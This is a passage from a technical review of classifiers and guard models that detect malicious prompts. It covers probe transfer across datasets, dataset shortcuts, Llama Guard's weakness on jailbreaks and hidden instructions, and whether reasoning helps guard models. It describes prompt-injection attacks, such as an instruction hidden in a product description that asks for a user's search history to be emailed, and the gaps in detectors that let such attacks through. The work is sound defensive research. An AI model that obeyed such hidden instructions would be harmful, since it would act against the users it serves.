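The four models score about the same in cross-validation, but the two Qwen models score well below the others under LODO. The Qwen models are also the smallest, but size can't fully explain the difference, since Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.910 under LODO, no better than the 8B version. Fomin did not run cross-validation on the 70B model because of the cost. Fomin also chose the layer for each model partly by its LODO accuracy, which uses the held-out labels, so the true gaps between cross-validation and LODO may be slightly larger.

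Pooling can exaggerate the gap. The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 different probes, and if one probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. In cross-validation the probes train on nearly identical data, so their scores stay comparable. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the protocol on 29 datasets with five types of probe. For the seven datasets that contain both labels, they reported both the mean AUC within datasets and the pooled AUC. One complex probe had a mean AUC of 0.918 and a pooled AUC of 0.810. The simple linear probe had 0.814 and 0.796, so pooling probably explains only a small part of the gap in Fomin's main results, which used that kind of probe.

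### Results for each dataset

The individual results vary widely around the average. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe at a threshold of 0.5. For datasets with an official test split, the last column gives the probe's accuracy on that split when the rest of the dataset was in the training data.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Correct, held out | Correct, dataset in training |
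|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | – |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 100% | 42.8% | – |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% | – |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% | – |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% | – |
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of tools | 100% | 98.9% | – |
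| LLMail | Emails written to hijack an assistant | 100% | 71.4% | – |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Jayavibhav | Various attacks and harmless prompts | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Various attacks and harmless prompts | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| SafeGuard | Various attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Deepset | Various attacks and harmless prompts | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
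| Enron | Business emails | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| Four other harmless sets | Instructions and chat prompts | 0% | 92.4–99.6% | – |

The probe loses about one point on SafeGuard when that dataset is held out of training, and 25 points on Jayavibhav. It loses little on Deepset, but it does poorly there even with Deepset in the training data, which may point to noisy labels. Deepset's test split also has only 116 items. On Enron, holding out the dataset raises the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. Without Enron, many of the emails left in the training data are attacks from LLMail and BIPIA, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format with attacks.

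HarmBench and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe catches 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. With HarmBench held out, AdvBench's 520 prompts are the only dedicated set of plain harmful requests left for training, about half a percent of the total. When Fomin withheld both, the probe trained mostly on jailbreaks and injections, and its accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The scores on these two datasets therefore depend heavily on whether the training data includes a similar one.

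Some of the probe's misses on HarmBench come from where it reads the activations. Reading four tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. No layer or position was best for every dataset. Probes on the raw activations of a larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B, still caught only 46% to 52% of HarmBench.

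Probes on different base models can perform very differently on the same dataset. The Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent examples, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. Two probes that read different layers of Llama-3.3-70B detected 28.7% and 64.8%.

### The evidence for shortcuts

Probes can recognize datasets only if the activations carry information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin tested this by training a classifier to identify the source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

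That proves a shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it. Fomin therefore trained a second probe on the sparse features and measured how much each feature's weight depends on any single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ].

A feature whose weight is 2.0 with all the data has a retention of 0.9 if its lowest weight with one dataset held out is 1.8. Its retention is 0.1 if holding out a dataset cuts the weight to 0.2, and negative if the weight changes sign. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut when its retention is 0.5 or less. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of the 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%) were shortcuts.

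These percentages depend on the retention cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 56%. Low retention also does not always indicate a shortcut, because a feature that detects a real kind of attack will lose its weight if only one dataset contains that attack. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts and is the largest single source of shortcut features, with six. Some of these may detect attempts to steal a password.

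Checking whether a feature fires mostly on malicious prompts doesn't identify every unstable feature. Of Llama's 14 unstable features, eight fired at similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts, but the other six fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious ones. One of those six looked like a strong sign of an attack, yet it kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was held out of training.

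Fomin also compared the direction in activation space that the probe uses to detect malicious prompts with the 16 directions that best identify the source dataset. About 9.2% of the probe's direction lies within the space spanned by those 16, compared with 0.4% for a random space of the same size. Removing the 16 directions lowered average LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random ones barely changed it.

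Some overlap would exist even if the probe detected only real attacks, because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Telling AdvBench apart from a set of harmless instructions, for example, is partly the same task as detecting malice. Fomin therefore describes the overlap as consistent with the two signals being entangled, not as proof that they are.

### Attempts to close the gap

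Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in LODO score (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Giving items from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
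| Balancing malicious and harmless items | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting the 22 unstable features | +0.7 |

The average changes were small, but accuracy on individual datasets rose or fell sharply. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The first remedy gained 13 points on BIPIA and lost 9 on Mosscap, and its results varied between runs. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so better versions may exist. None of the seven remedies adds new training text. Karne closed most of a similar gap in Qwen3Guard by training it on reworded requests.

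The most direct test of the shortcut explanation was to delete Llama's unstable features and retrain. If those features had caused the poor transfer, deleting them should have helped, but the mean AUC over the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and take their place, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin (2026) repeat this point in *Prompted to Discriminate*, a later study of appended instructions.

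The experiment shows that the probes transfer much less well than cross-validation suggests, but not why. Dataset shortcuts are one possible cause. New kinds of attack and different labelling policies would also lower LODO scores, even for a classifier that used no shortcuts.

### Comparison with Llama Guard

Fomin compared Llama Guard 3 with the Llama-3.1-8B probe on the same prompts. Llama Guard flagged 3.0% of the prompts in the harmless datasets, so the table gives the probe's recall at a threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

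| Type of prompt | Caught by Llama Guard 3 | Caught by the probe, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% |

Meta built Llama Guard to detect harmful content, and a request to reveal a password or forward an email may contain none, so its weakness on the last two rows is not really a failure of transfer. The jailbreak result is more worrying. Even if Llama Guard missed every prompt from Yanismiraoui, which supplied a third of the jailbreaks, it caught at most 44% of the malicious prompts in WildJailbreak. Llama Guard 2 had also done far worse on jailbreaks than on direct requests in WildGuardTest.

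On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard beats the probe by more than 30 points. Meta has not published all of Llama Guard's training data, which may have included AdvBench or HarmBench. Llama Guard was also trained on many more examples of harmful requests than the probe, which had only a few hundred. The probe's poor result on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence about guard models, most of which score very well on that benchmark.

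Specialized injection detectors have the opposite profile. ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. That is arguably correct for a tool built to find injections, and it shows that two "malicious prompt" classifiers may have little in common.

Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge, with four prompts. Recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, depending on the prompt. The prompt with the highest recall asked the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

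### How much the results say about harmfulness

The overall LODO scores mostly measure how well classifiers detect prompt injection. Of the roughly 49,000 malicious prompts in the collection, about half come from the three datasets of hidden instructions and another fifth from Mosscap. AdvBench and HarmBench together supply 920, or 2%. Detecting prompt injection is also a different problem from detecting harmful requests. In one InjecAgent example, a product description contains a hidden request to email someone's search history. The request is malicious because of where it appears, and it might be ordinary if the user had typed it.

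A second limit is that most of the datasets contain only one label, so a probe can score perfectly on one of them by flagging everything or nothing. Fomin found that the gap persists without these datasets. Across five datasets with both labels, accuracy fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points between cross-validation and LODO. That average excludes BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. (Fomin gives 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this can't describe the main probe, whose 63.1% on BIPIA leaves room for a loss of at most 36.9.)

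An experiment by David and colleagues shows that a high score on a single-label dataset can be misleading. Their linear probe, also on Llama-3.1-8B, caught every attack in InjecAgent when that dataset was held out. But when they held out the two sets of harmless tool-use conversations in their collection, the same type of probe passed only 7.3% of the prompts in one and 0.4% in the other. It was apparently flagging almost anything that involved tools. Fomin's collection had no harmless tool-use conversations, so the 98.9% on InjecAgent could have the same explanation.

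A dataset's LODO score also depends on which other datasets are in the collection. David and colleagues' linear probe wrongly flagged 39% of OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions, compared with 2% for Fomin's probe on the same base model and layer. The two teams trained their probes somewhat differently, but the larger collection clearly didn't guarantee better transfer. Recall on HarmBench was almost the same in both experiments, at 43.0% and 42.8%. More complex probes detected as much as 68% of HarmBench. Across all 29 datasets, the choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy far more than the type of probe did.

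Fomin acknowledges that LODO is too easy when the datasets are related, and can be too easy or too hard when they are unlike real traffic. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts have exact copies in another dataset. All the copies are harmless, so they probably help the probe on harmless sources and make the gap look smaller.

### The same design without prompt injection

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, offer better evidence about harmfulness because they held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn and included no prompt-injection datasets. They trained probes on nine base models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table compares three types of probe, with results averaged over the base models. The first uses a single layer, chosen using the training data. The second measures how far a prompt lies along the line from the average harmless prompt to the average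 harmful one, and combines the results from all layers. The third, Geometry-Lite, summarizes several such measurements across layers.

| Held-out benchmark (AUC) | Best single layer | Class averages, all layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.798 |
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.763 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.862 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
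| SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.903 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.974 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| *Average, held out* | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.898 |
| *All benchmarks in training* | 0.941 | 0.911 | 0.955 |

The single-layer probe drops by ten points, about as much as Fomin's probes do, so the gap is not unique to prompt injection. The last two rows aren't perfectly comparable. The bottom row pools all seven benchmarks, so a probe can score higher by telling the benchmarks apart, while the row above averages scores computed within each benchmark.

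Even so, the probes' average AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 on benchmarks they never trained on is well above chance, so some of what they learn about harmful prompts carries over between benchmarks. The probes do worst on ToxicChat, which contains real user queries, and on BeaverTails, whose labels also take the response into account and may be hard to predict from the prompt alone.

The probe based on class averages is the worst of the three when every benchmark is in the training data, but it loses only two points when one is held out. Sim and Park measured how well each method separates harmful from harmless prompts. The fitted linear boundary kept only 43% of its training separation on the held-out benchmark, while the class averages kept all of theirs. A fitted boundary can rely on small regularities in the training benchmarks that don't recur elsewhere, and the difference between two averages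 is less able to do so.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of attack. Fomin tested a similar method, which compares each prompt's distance from the average malicious prompt with its distance from the average harmless one. It had lower LODO accuracy than the fitted probe (76.0% against 81.8%), mainly because it missed more hidden instructions, but it raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets.

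### Predicting a guard model's errors

Retraining a guard model once for each dataset would take a lot of compute, but researchers can apply LODO to a second model that checks the guard model's verdicts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) designed such a checker for companies whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' prompts. It receives a prompt and a guard model's verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label. They trained checkers on 12 datasets at a time and tested each on a thirteenth. As in Fomin's collection, many of the datasets contain prompt injections.

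The strongest classifiers were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten labelled examples from the other datasets. The table shows the range for three ways of choosing the instruction and examples, with each held-out dataset weighted equally.

| Guard model | Verdicts correct | Correct judgments by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82–84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76–79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 81–83% |

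All three guard models missed about half or more of the malicious items, which is unsurprising for models built mainly to detect harmful content. There are only two labels, so rejecting a "safe" verdict means calling the prompt unsafe, and judging whether a verdict is correct amounts to classifying the prompt again. Reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 rejected would raise Granite Guardian's accuracy from 58% to as much as 84%. The result is therefore better evidence of GPT-5.4's ability to classify unfamiliar prompts than of any pattern in the guard models' mistakes.

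Cheaper checkers transferred less reliably. A fine-tuned Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, improved on all three guard models by 7 to 15 points. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did worse than accepting the verdicts of Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard unchecked. Even GPT-5.4 improved on Qwen3Guard's verdicts for only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

Except for GPT-5.4, which gave only yes-or-no answers, the checkers gave probabilities that were poorly calibrated on held-out datasets, with expected calibration errors of at least 20%. The checkers' rankings of the verdicts were more useful. Across all the held-out items, the guard models were wrong 33% to 44% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts that the best checker ranked highest reduced the error rate to 10%, but left just 24% to 36% of the verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues chose those cut-offs using the held-out labels. A company that couldn't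 read its users' prompts would have to choose a cut-off using other data, and the error rate might not stay at 10%.

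## Experiments that change the training objective

Leaving a dataset out of training shows how much accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar text, but not how to reduce that loss. One option is to change the training objective, the quantity that training optimises. Developers have tried four objectives: predicting a verdict word, training a separate output layer for the labels, writing out reasoning before the verdict, and modelling the text itself under each label. Few comparisons keep both the base model and the training examples the same, which is necessary to isolate the effect of the objective.

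### The formulas

Let x be the text and y its correct label. Most guard models learn to predict a verdict word by minimising

L = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct word. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

A classification head replaces the model's vocabulary with a small output layer that has one score per label. The model turns the text into a vector h, the head multiplies h by a weight matrix W, and training minimises

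L = −log softmax(Wh)_y,

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss works the same way as before, but the base model no longer has to generate text. It can be an encoder, a model that reads a whole passage in both directions at once.

A reasoning model learns to write an explanation r, made up of tokens (words or parts of words) r_1 to r_T, and then the verdict:

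L = −Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1)) − log p(y | x, r).

Most of this loss comes from the explanation. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per item, whereas a version without reasoning writes 17.

The last objective reverses the direction of prediction. The model estimates how probable the text is given each label, and the classifier compares the two:

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

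The classifier labels the text harmful when s(x) is above zero. Unlike a model that predicts labels, which can ignore any word that doesn't help distinguish them, a model of the text has to account for every word.

### GuardReasoner's case for reasoning

Supporters of training guard models to reason expect it to help most on unfamiliar material. *RSafe* (2025), which trains its guard model to reason using reinforcement learning, predicts that reasoning will make the model more robust to attacks and new categories of harm. *GuardReasoner* argues that a model that reasons can describe harms outside a fixed list.

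GuardReasoner used GPT-4o to write reasoning for 127,544 examples from the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, giving it the correct label for each. GuardReasoner then fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on the result.

In a second stage, they sampled several answers to each example and kept the examples that drew both right and wrong ones. The model learned to prefer the right answer through a weighted form of direct preference optimization, with the loss

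L = −α log σ(A − B), where A = β log [p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) / p_ref(r⁺, y⁺ | x)].

Here r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and verdict of a right answer, p_ref is the model before this stage, and B is the same quantity as A, but computed for a wrong answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p_ref. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that the model usually got wrong.

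The table gives the average F1 over three tasks: prompt harmfulness, response harmfulness and refusal detection.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's data, verdicts only | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| All four datasets, verdicts only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| All four datasets, with reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, plus the second stage | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Reasoning appears to add between 6 and 16 points, but the verdict-only models are suspiciously weak, probably because something went wrong in training or scoring them. The verdict-only 8B model did worse than the 1B model trained on the same data, and 11 points worse than an 8B model trained on WildGuard's data alone. Its F1 on refusals fell from 87.7 to 56.6 when the team added the other three datasets. The gains from reasoning are also erratic, since on responses it added 12.5 points for the 3B model and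 less than half a point for the other two.

### Which of GuardReasoner's scores measure transfer

GuardReasoner's 13 test sets include six from the same sources as its training data. SafeRLHF may be a seventh, since the paper lists SafeRLHF's training split among the sources but leaves it out of the count of training examples. The table compares the 8B GuardReasoner model with WildGuard, which gives verdicts without reasoning.

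| Test set | Source in GuardReasoner's training data | WildGuard 7B | GuardReasoner 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 70.8 | 78.8 | +8.0 |
| Aegis | Yes | 89.4 | 90.2 | +0.8 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Yes | 88.9 | 89.2 | +0.3 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | Yes | 75.4 | 78.2 | +2.8 |
| WildGuardTest, refusals | Yes | 88.6 | 88.9 | +0.3 |
| BeaverTails | Yes | 84.4 | 87.6 | +3.2 |
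| SafeRLHF | Unclear | 64.2 | 70.0 | +5.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 72.1 | 72.0 | −0.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench, prompts | No | 98.9 | 91.9 | −7.0 |
| HarmBench, responses | No | 86.3 | 85.5 | −0.8 |
| XSTest-Resp, harm | No | 94.7 | 94.3 | −0.4 |
| XSTest-Resp, refusals | No | 94.7 | 93.7 | −1.0 |

GuardReasoner beats WildGuard on all six test sets that share a source with GuardReasoner's training data and on none of the other six. Its biggest lead is on ToxicChat, which WildGuard never trained on. These results don't support the claim that GuardReasoner generalizes better, but they also don't prove that reasoning is useless on new data, because the two models have different base models.

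The overall average hides this pattern because test sets that share a source with the training data make up about 70% of it, or 79% if SafeRLHF is counted among them. *GuardReasoner* weights each test set by its size within a task and then averages the three tasks.

The team also reports that correcting wrong labels raised the 8B model's average from 84.1 to 91.0. But the annotators rechecked a sample of the items GuardReasoner had got wrong, and they could see its explanations as they did so. Choosing corrections this way favours GuardReasoner over other models, and persuasive explanations may have influenced some of the new labels.

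### The same base model with and without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, followed up on GuardReasoner's results by training two versions of the same base model on GuardReasoner's public training data. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. The examples, optimiser and training schedule were the same, but only the reasoning version learned from GPT-4o's explanations. Na trained every version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results over the same 13 test sets.

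| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large, with classification heads | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, reasoning made no measurable difference. The standard deviation of the scores between seeds was at most 0.4 points, so an effect of more than about a point would probably have been detectable. Reasoning made T5 much worse, but Na gives that result less weight because small models of T5's type can make mistakes when they generate long text.

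The reasoning version of the 1B model scored 81.0 in the GuardReasoner paper, before the second training stage, and 81.35 in Na's test. The verdict-only version scored 74.7 in the GuardReasoner paper but 81.42 in Na's test. GuardReasoner's apparent gain on this model therefore comes almost entirely from a weak verdict-only baseline.

ModernBERT is an encoder, and Na calls the trained version LeanGuard. It has three heads, for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and training minimises the sum of their losses. LeanGuard beat the released GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which scored 82.05 and 82.50, and it used about a hundredth of the 1B model's computation. LeanGuard also differs from the Llama models in its size, architecture and more recent pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a classification head is a better objective than a verdict word. Na claims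 only that a small encoder is good enough. On HarmBench's held-out responses, LeanGuard scored lower than GuardReasoner-1B, at 81.6 compared with 84.5.

Changing the encoder's loss had little effect. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence, gave a score of 82.88. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, gave 81.83. Na also deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, and the encoder still scored 80.56 with 30% of the labels wrong. Na presents this result as evidence that heavier reasoning models are not more robust, but the test can't establish that because it compared the encoder only with a verdict-only T5.

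Na's null result mostly reflects performance on sets that share a source with the training data, which make up about 70% of the average. Reasoning could raise F1 by two points on the held-out sets and lower it by 0.9 points on the rest, and the average would hardly change.

### Scores on held-out sets alone

An earlier experiment at NVIDIA had a similar result. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's data with and without added reasoning. The reasoning was written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given the correct labels. Adding it raised the average F1 over nine test sets only from 83.2 to 84.1. They repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B.

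Five of the nine sets supplied no training data. The others come from WildGuardTest and the related Aegis 2.0. The table separates the two groups. It also includes models that were trained with reasoning in half of the examples and then gave verdicts without reasoning.

| Model | OpenAI Mod. | ToxicChat | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest-Resp | JailbreakBench | Held-out average | Related average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
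| 8B, verdict only | 72.4 | 71.7 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| 8B, reasoning | 79.3 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 81.9 |
| 8B, mixed training, no reasoning in use | 79.6 | 74.4 | 99.5 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| 4B, verdict only | 65.7 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| 4B, reasoning | 75.8 | 72.7 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| 4B, mixed training, no reasoning in use | 71.0 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

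Reasoning raised the held-out average by 2.3 points on the larger model and 4.0 on the smaller one, and barely changed the scores on the related sets. This is the best evidence that reasoning helps transfer, but the gain is uneven. Scores on OpenAI Moderation improved a lot for both models, while scores on XSTest-Resp rose by 5.9 points for one and 0.8 for the other. The reported variation comes from running each model four times rather than retraining it, so some of the differences could be specific to a single training run.

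One possible explanation is that reasoning makes the model less strict. OpenAI Moderation has lenient labels, and Qwen3Guard gained 12.5 points there by switching to its loose mode. The 8B reasoning model also lost 4.2 points on Aegis 2.0's responses, as might happen with a more lenient model. But the 8B model with mixed training gained as much on OpenAI Moderation and lost nothing on those responses, which counts against this explanation. Scores that don't depend on a threshold, such as AUPRC, would settle the question, but Sreedhar and colleagues rely on F1.

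The mixed training also separates the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing out reasoning before answering. When the models answered immediately, the 8B model kept the whole gain and the 4B model kept about a third of it. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the training text, in which DeepSeek-R1 explains why each label is correct. The verdict-only versions never received this text, which contains knowledge from a model with 671 billion parameters. Long reasoning doesn't seem necessary, because an 8B model that learned from one-sentence explanations averaged 85.6 on the held-out sets.

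Sreedhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the approach behind RSafe, to train a reasoning model further on difficult examples. They rewarded it for correct verdicts, but its average F1 fell by 1.1 points.

### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

Na argues that reasoning guard models reach a verdict first and then generate reasoning to explain it. In one test, Na sampled the reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. In another, Na trained a probe on the model's activations at the point of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 near the start and 0.67 at the end.

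The first test is weaker than it looks, because a model whose reasoning determined the answer would also reach the same verdict most of the time. The probe is better evidence, but the average confidence could stay flat even if confidence rose on some inputs and fell on others.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) cut off a model's reasoning after each token and checked what verdict it would have given at that point. On one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average probability across all the harmless items that models wrongly flagged also rose steadily. This average exaggerates the effect because it leaves out any harmless items for which reasoning corrected the verdict. The results still show that reasoning can change an initially correct verdict to a wrong one.

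### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

A deployer that can tolerate few false alarms needs a classifier with good recall at a strict threshold, such as one that flags at most 1% of harmless items. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data and measured recall at a strict threshold with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy at the ordinary threshold but reduced recall at the strict one from 40.0% to 13.8%.

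At its default threshold, the reasoning version catches 76.9% of harmful items and flags 15.3% of harmless ones. Its recall falls to 46.0% when it is allowed to flag at most 5% of harmless items, to 32.2% at a limit of 3%, and to 13.8% at 1%.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items the model gets wrong. Without reasoning, more scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Recall falls because some harmless items score as high as the clearest harmful ones, so no threshold can separate them. Pushing scores towards 0 and 1 wouldn't reduce recall if their order stayed the same.

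A few such errors can reduce recall to zero on a small benchmark. XSTest-Resp has 368 harmless replies, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows three, and recall is zero if four harmless replies score higher than every harmful one. Chegini and colleagues measured zero recall at this limit for the reasoning version on XSTest-Resp and on HarmBench's responses, though at the default threshold it caught 97.4% and 89.0% of the harmful replies, respectively. At the 1% limit, its recall averaged 18% on the five test sets that share a source with its training data and 6% on OpenAI Moderation, HarmBench and XSTest-Resp, which don't.

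Na found a similar gap, with recall of 44.8% for the LeanGuard encoder and 10.1% for the reasoning model. These two models also differ in architecture, so the Apple result is better evidence that reasoning causes the gap.

The loss may be partly avoidable. These scores come from the probability of the verdict word after a single chain of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues combined the scores from the two modes and recovered most of the strengths of each. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked much worse, giving zero recall at the 1% limit on several datasets.

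### Modelling the text under each label

LLaDA-Guard, which narrowly had the highest average F1 among the thirteen released models compared earlier, is the main example of the fourth objective. Its score follows from Bayes' rule:

p(unsafe | x) = p(x | unsafe) p(unsafe) / [p(x | unsafe) p(unsafe) + p(x | safe) p(safe)].

If the two labels are equally common, p(unsafe) and p(safe) cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by p(x | safe) then gives

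p(unsafe | x) = e^s / (1 + e^s), where s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

For a response, both probabilities also depend on the prompt, but only the words of the response count towards the score.

Take the prompt "how to kill a mosquito", and suppose that only two words differ in probability between the labels. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Probability given "unsafe" | Probability given "safe" | Difference in logs |
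|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.020 | 0.005 | +1.39 |
| mosquito | 0.001 | 0.020 | −3.00 |
| *Total, s* | | | −1.61 |

The word "kill" is evidence of harm, but "mosquito" is stronger evidence against it. The probability of "unsafe" is e^(−1.61) / (1 + e^(−1.61)), or 17%, so the classifier allows the prompt. With "kill" alone, the probability would have been 80%.

If the two likelihoods were exact, no other test could have higher recall at the same false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But LLaDA-Guard only estimates them. Its base model is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones around them. For each label, the classifier hides a random 15% of the tokens, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden ones and scales the sum up to the full length (for a 100-token text, it multiplies by 100/15). It does this three times and averages the results.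 Together, the three samples hide only about 39% of the tokens on average, so the estimate varies with which tokens are hidden.

Lek and colleagues trained the model with two terms:

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(x | y),

where p(y | x) comes from the score s as above, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary classification loss applied to an unusual score, so it still rewards any feature that separates the labels, including a shortcut. Only the second makes the model explain the rest of the text.

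To measure the benefit, they took the trained model and also had it predict the verdict word directly.

| F1 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Mod. | XSTest | BeaverTails | XSTest-Resp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 75.7 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Comparing the text under each label | 77.6 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 92.8 | 83.3 |

(The paper prints the second average as 86.0, but that is a misprint. The individual scores average 83.3, which also matches the gain of 4.06 points that the paper gives.)

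The gain in F1 averages 1.3 points on the three prompt benchmarks and 8.2 on the two response benchmarks. Much of this difference is probably due to the classification threshold, because AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose by similar amounts, 2.6 points on prompts and 2.9 on responses. On BeaverTails, AUPRC rose by only 1.9 points, while F1 rose by 8.8.

This comparison is unfair to the direct verdict because both methods use the same weights, which were trained to reconstruct prompts and responses. A fair test would train a second copy of the base model to predict verdict words from the same 40,000 examples. That model might well close the gap. WildGuard, which learned to predict verdict words, also averages 83.3 on these five benchmarks, though it started from a different base model and trained on more data.

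Lek and colleagues also looked for signs that other guard models rely on shortcuts. When they revealed XSTest prompts a tenth at a time, models that predict a verdict word often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty at a single phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's estimate changed more gradually. When they placed a harmful cue at different points in a long stretch of harmless filler, several of the other models did worse if the cue came early, while LLaDA-Guard's F1 hardly changed. These results fit the theory, but reading direction could also explain them, because the other models read text from left to right and LLaDA-Guard reads in both directions. Testing an encoder trained on verdicts, such as LeanGuard, would help separate the two explanations, because it reads in both directions but doesn't model the text.

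### Adding harm categories and jailbreak strategies

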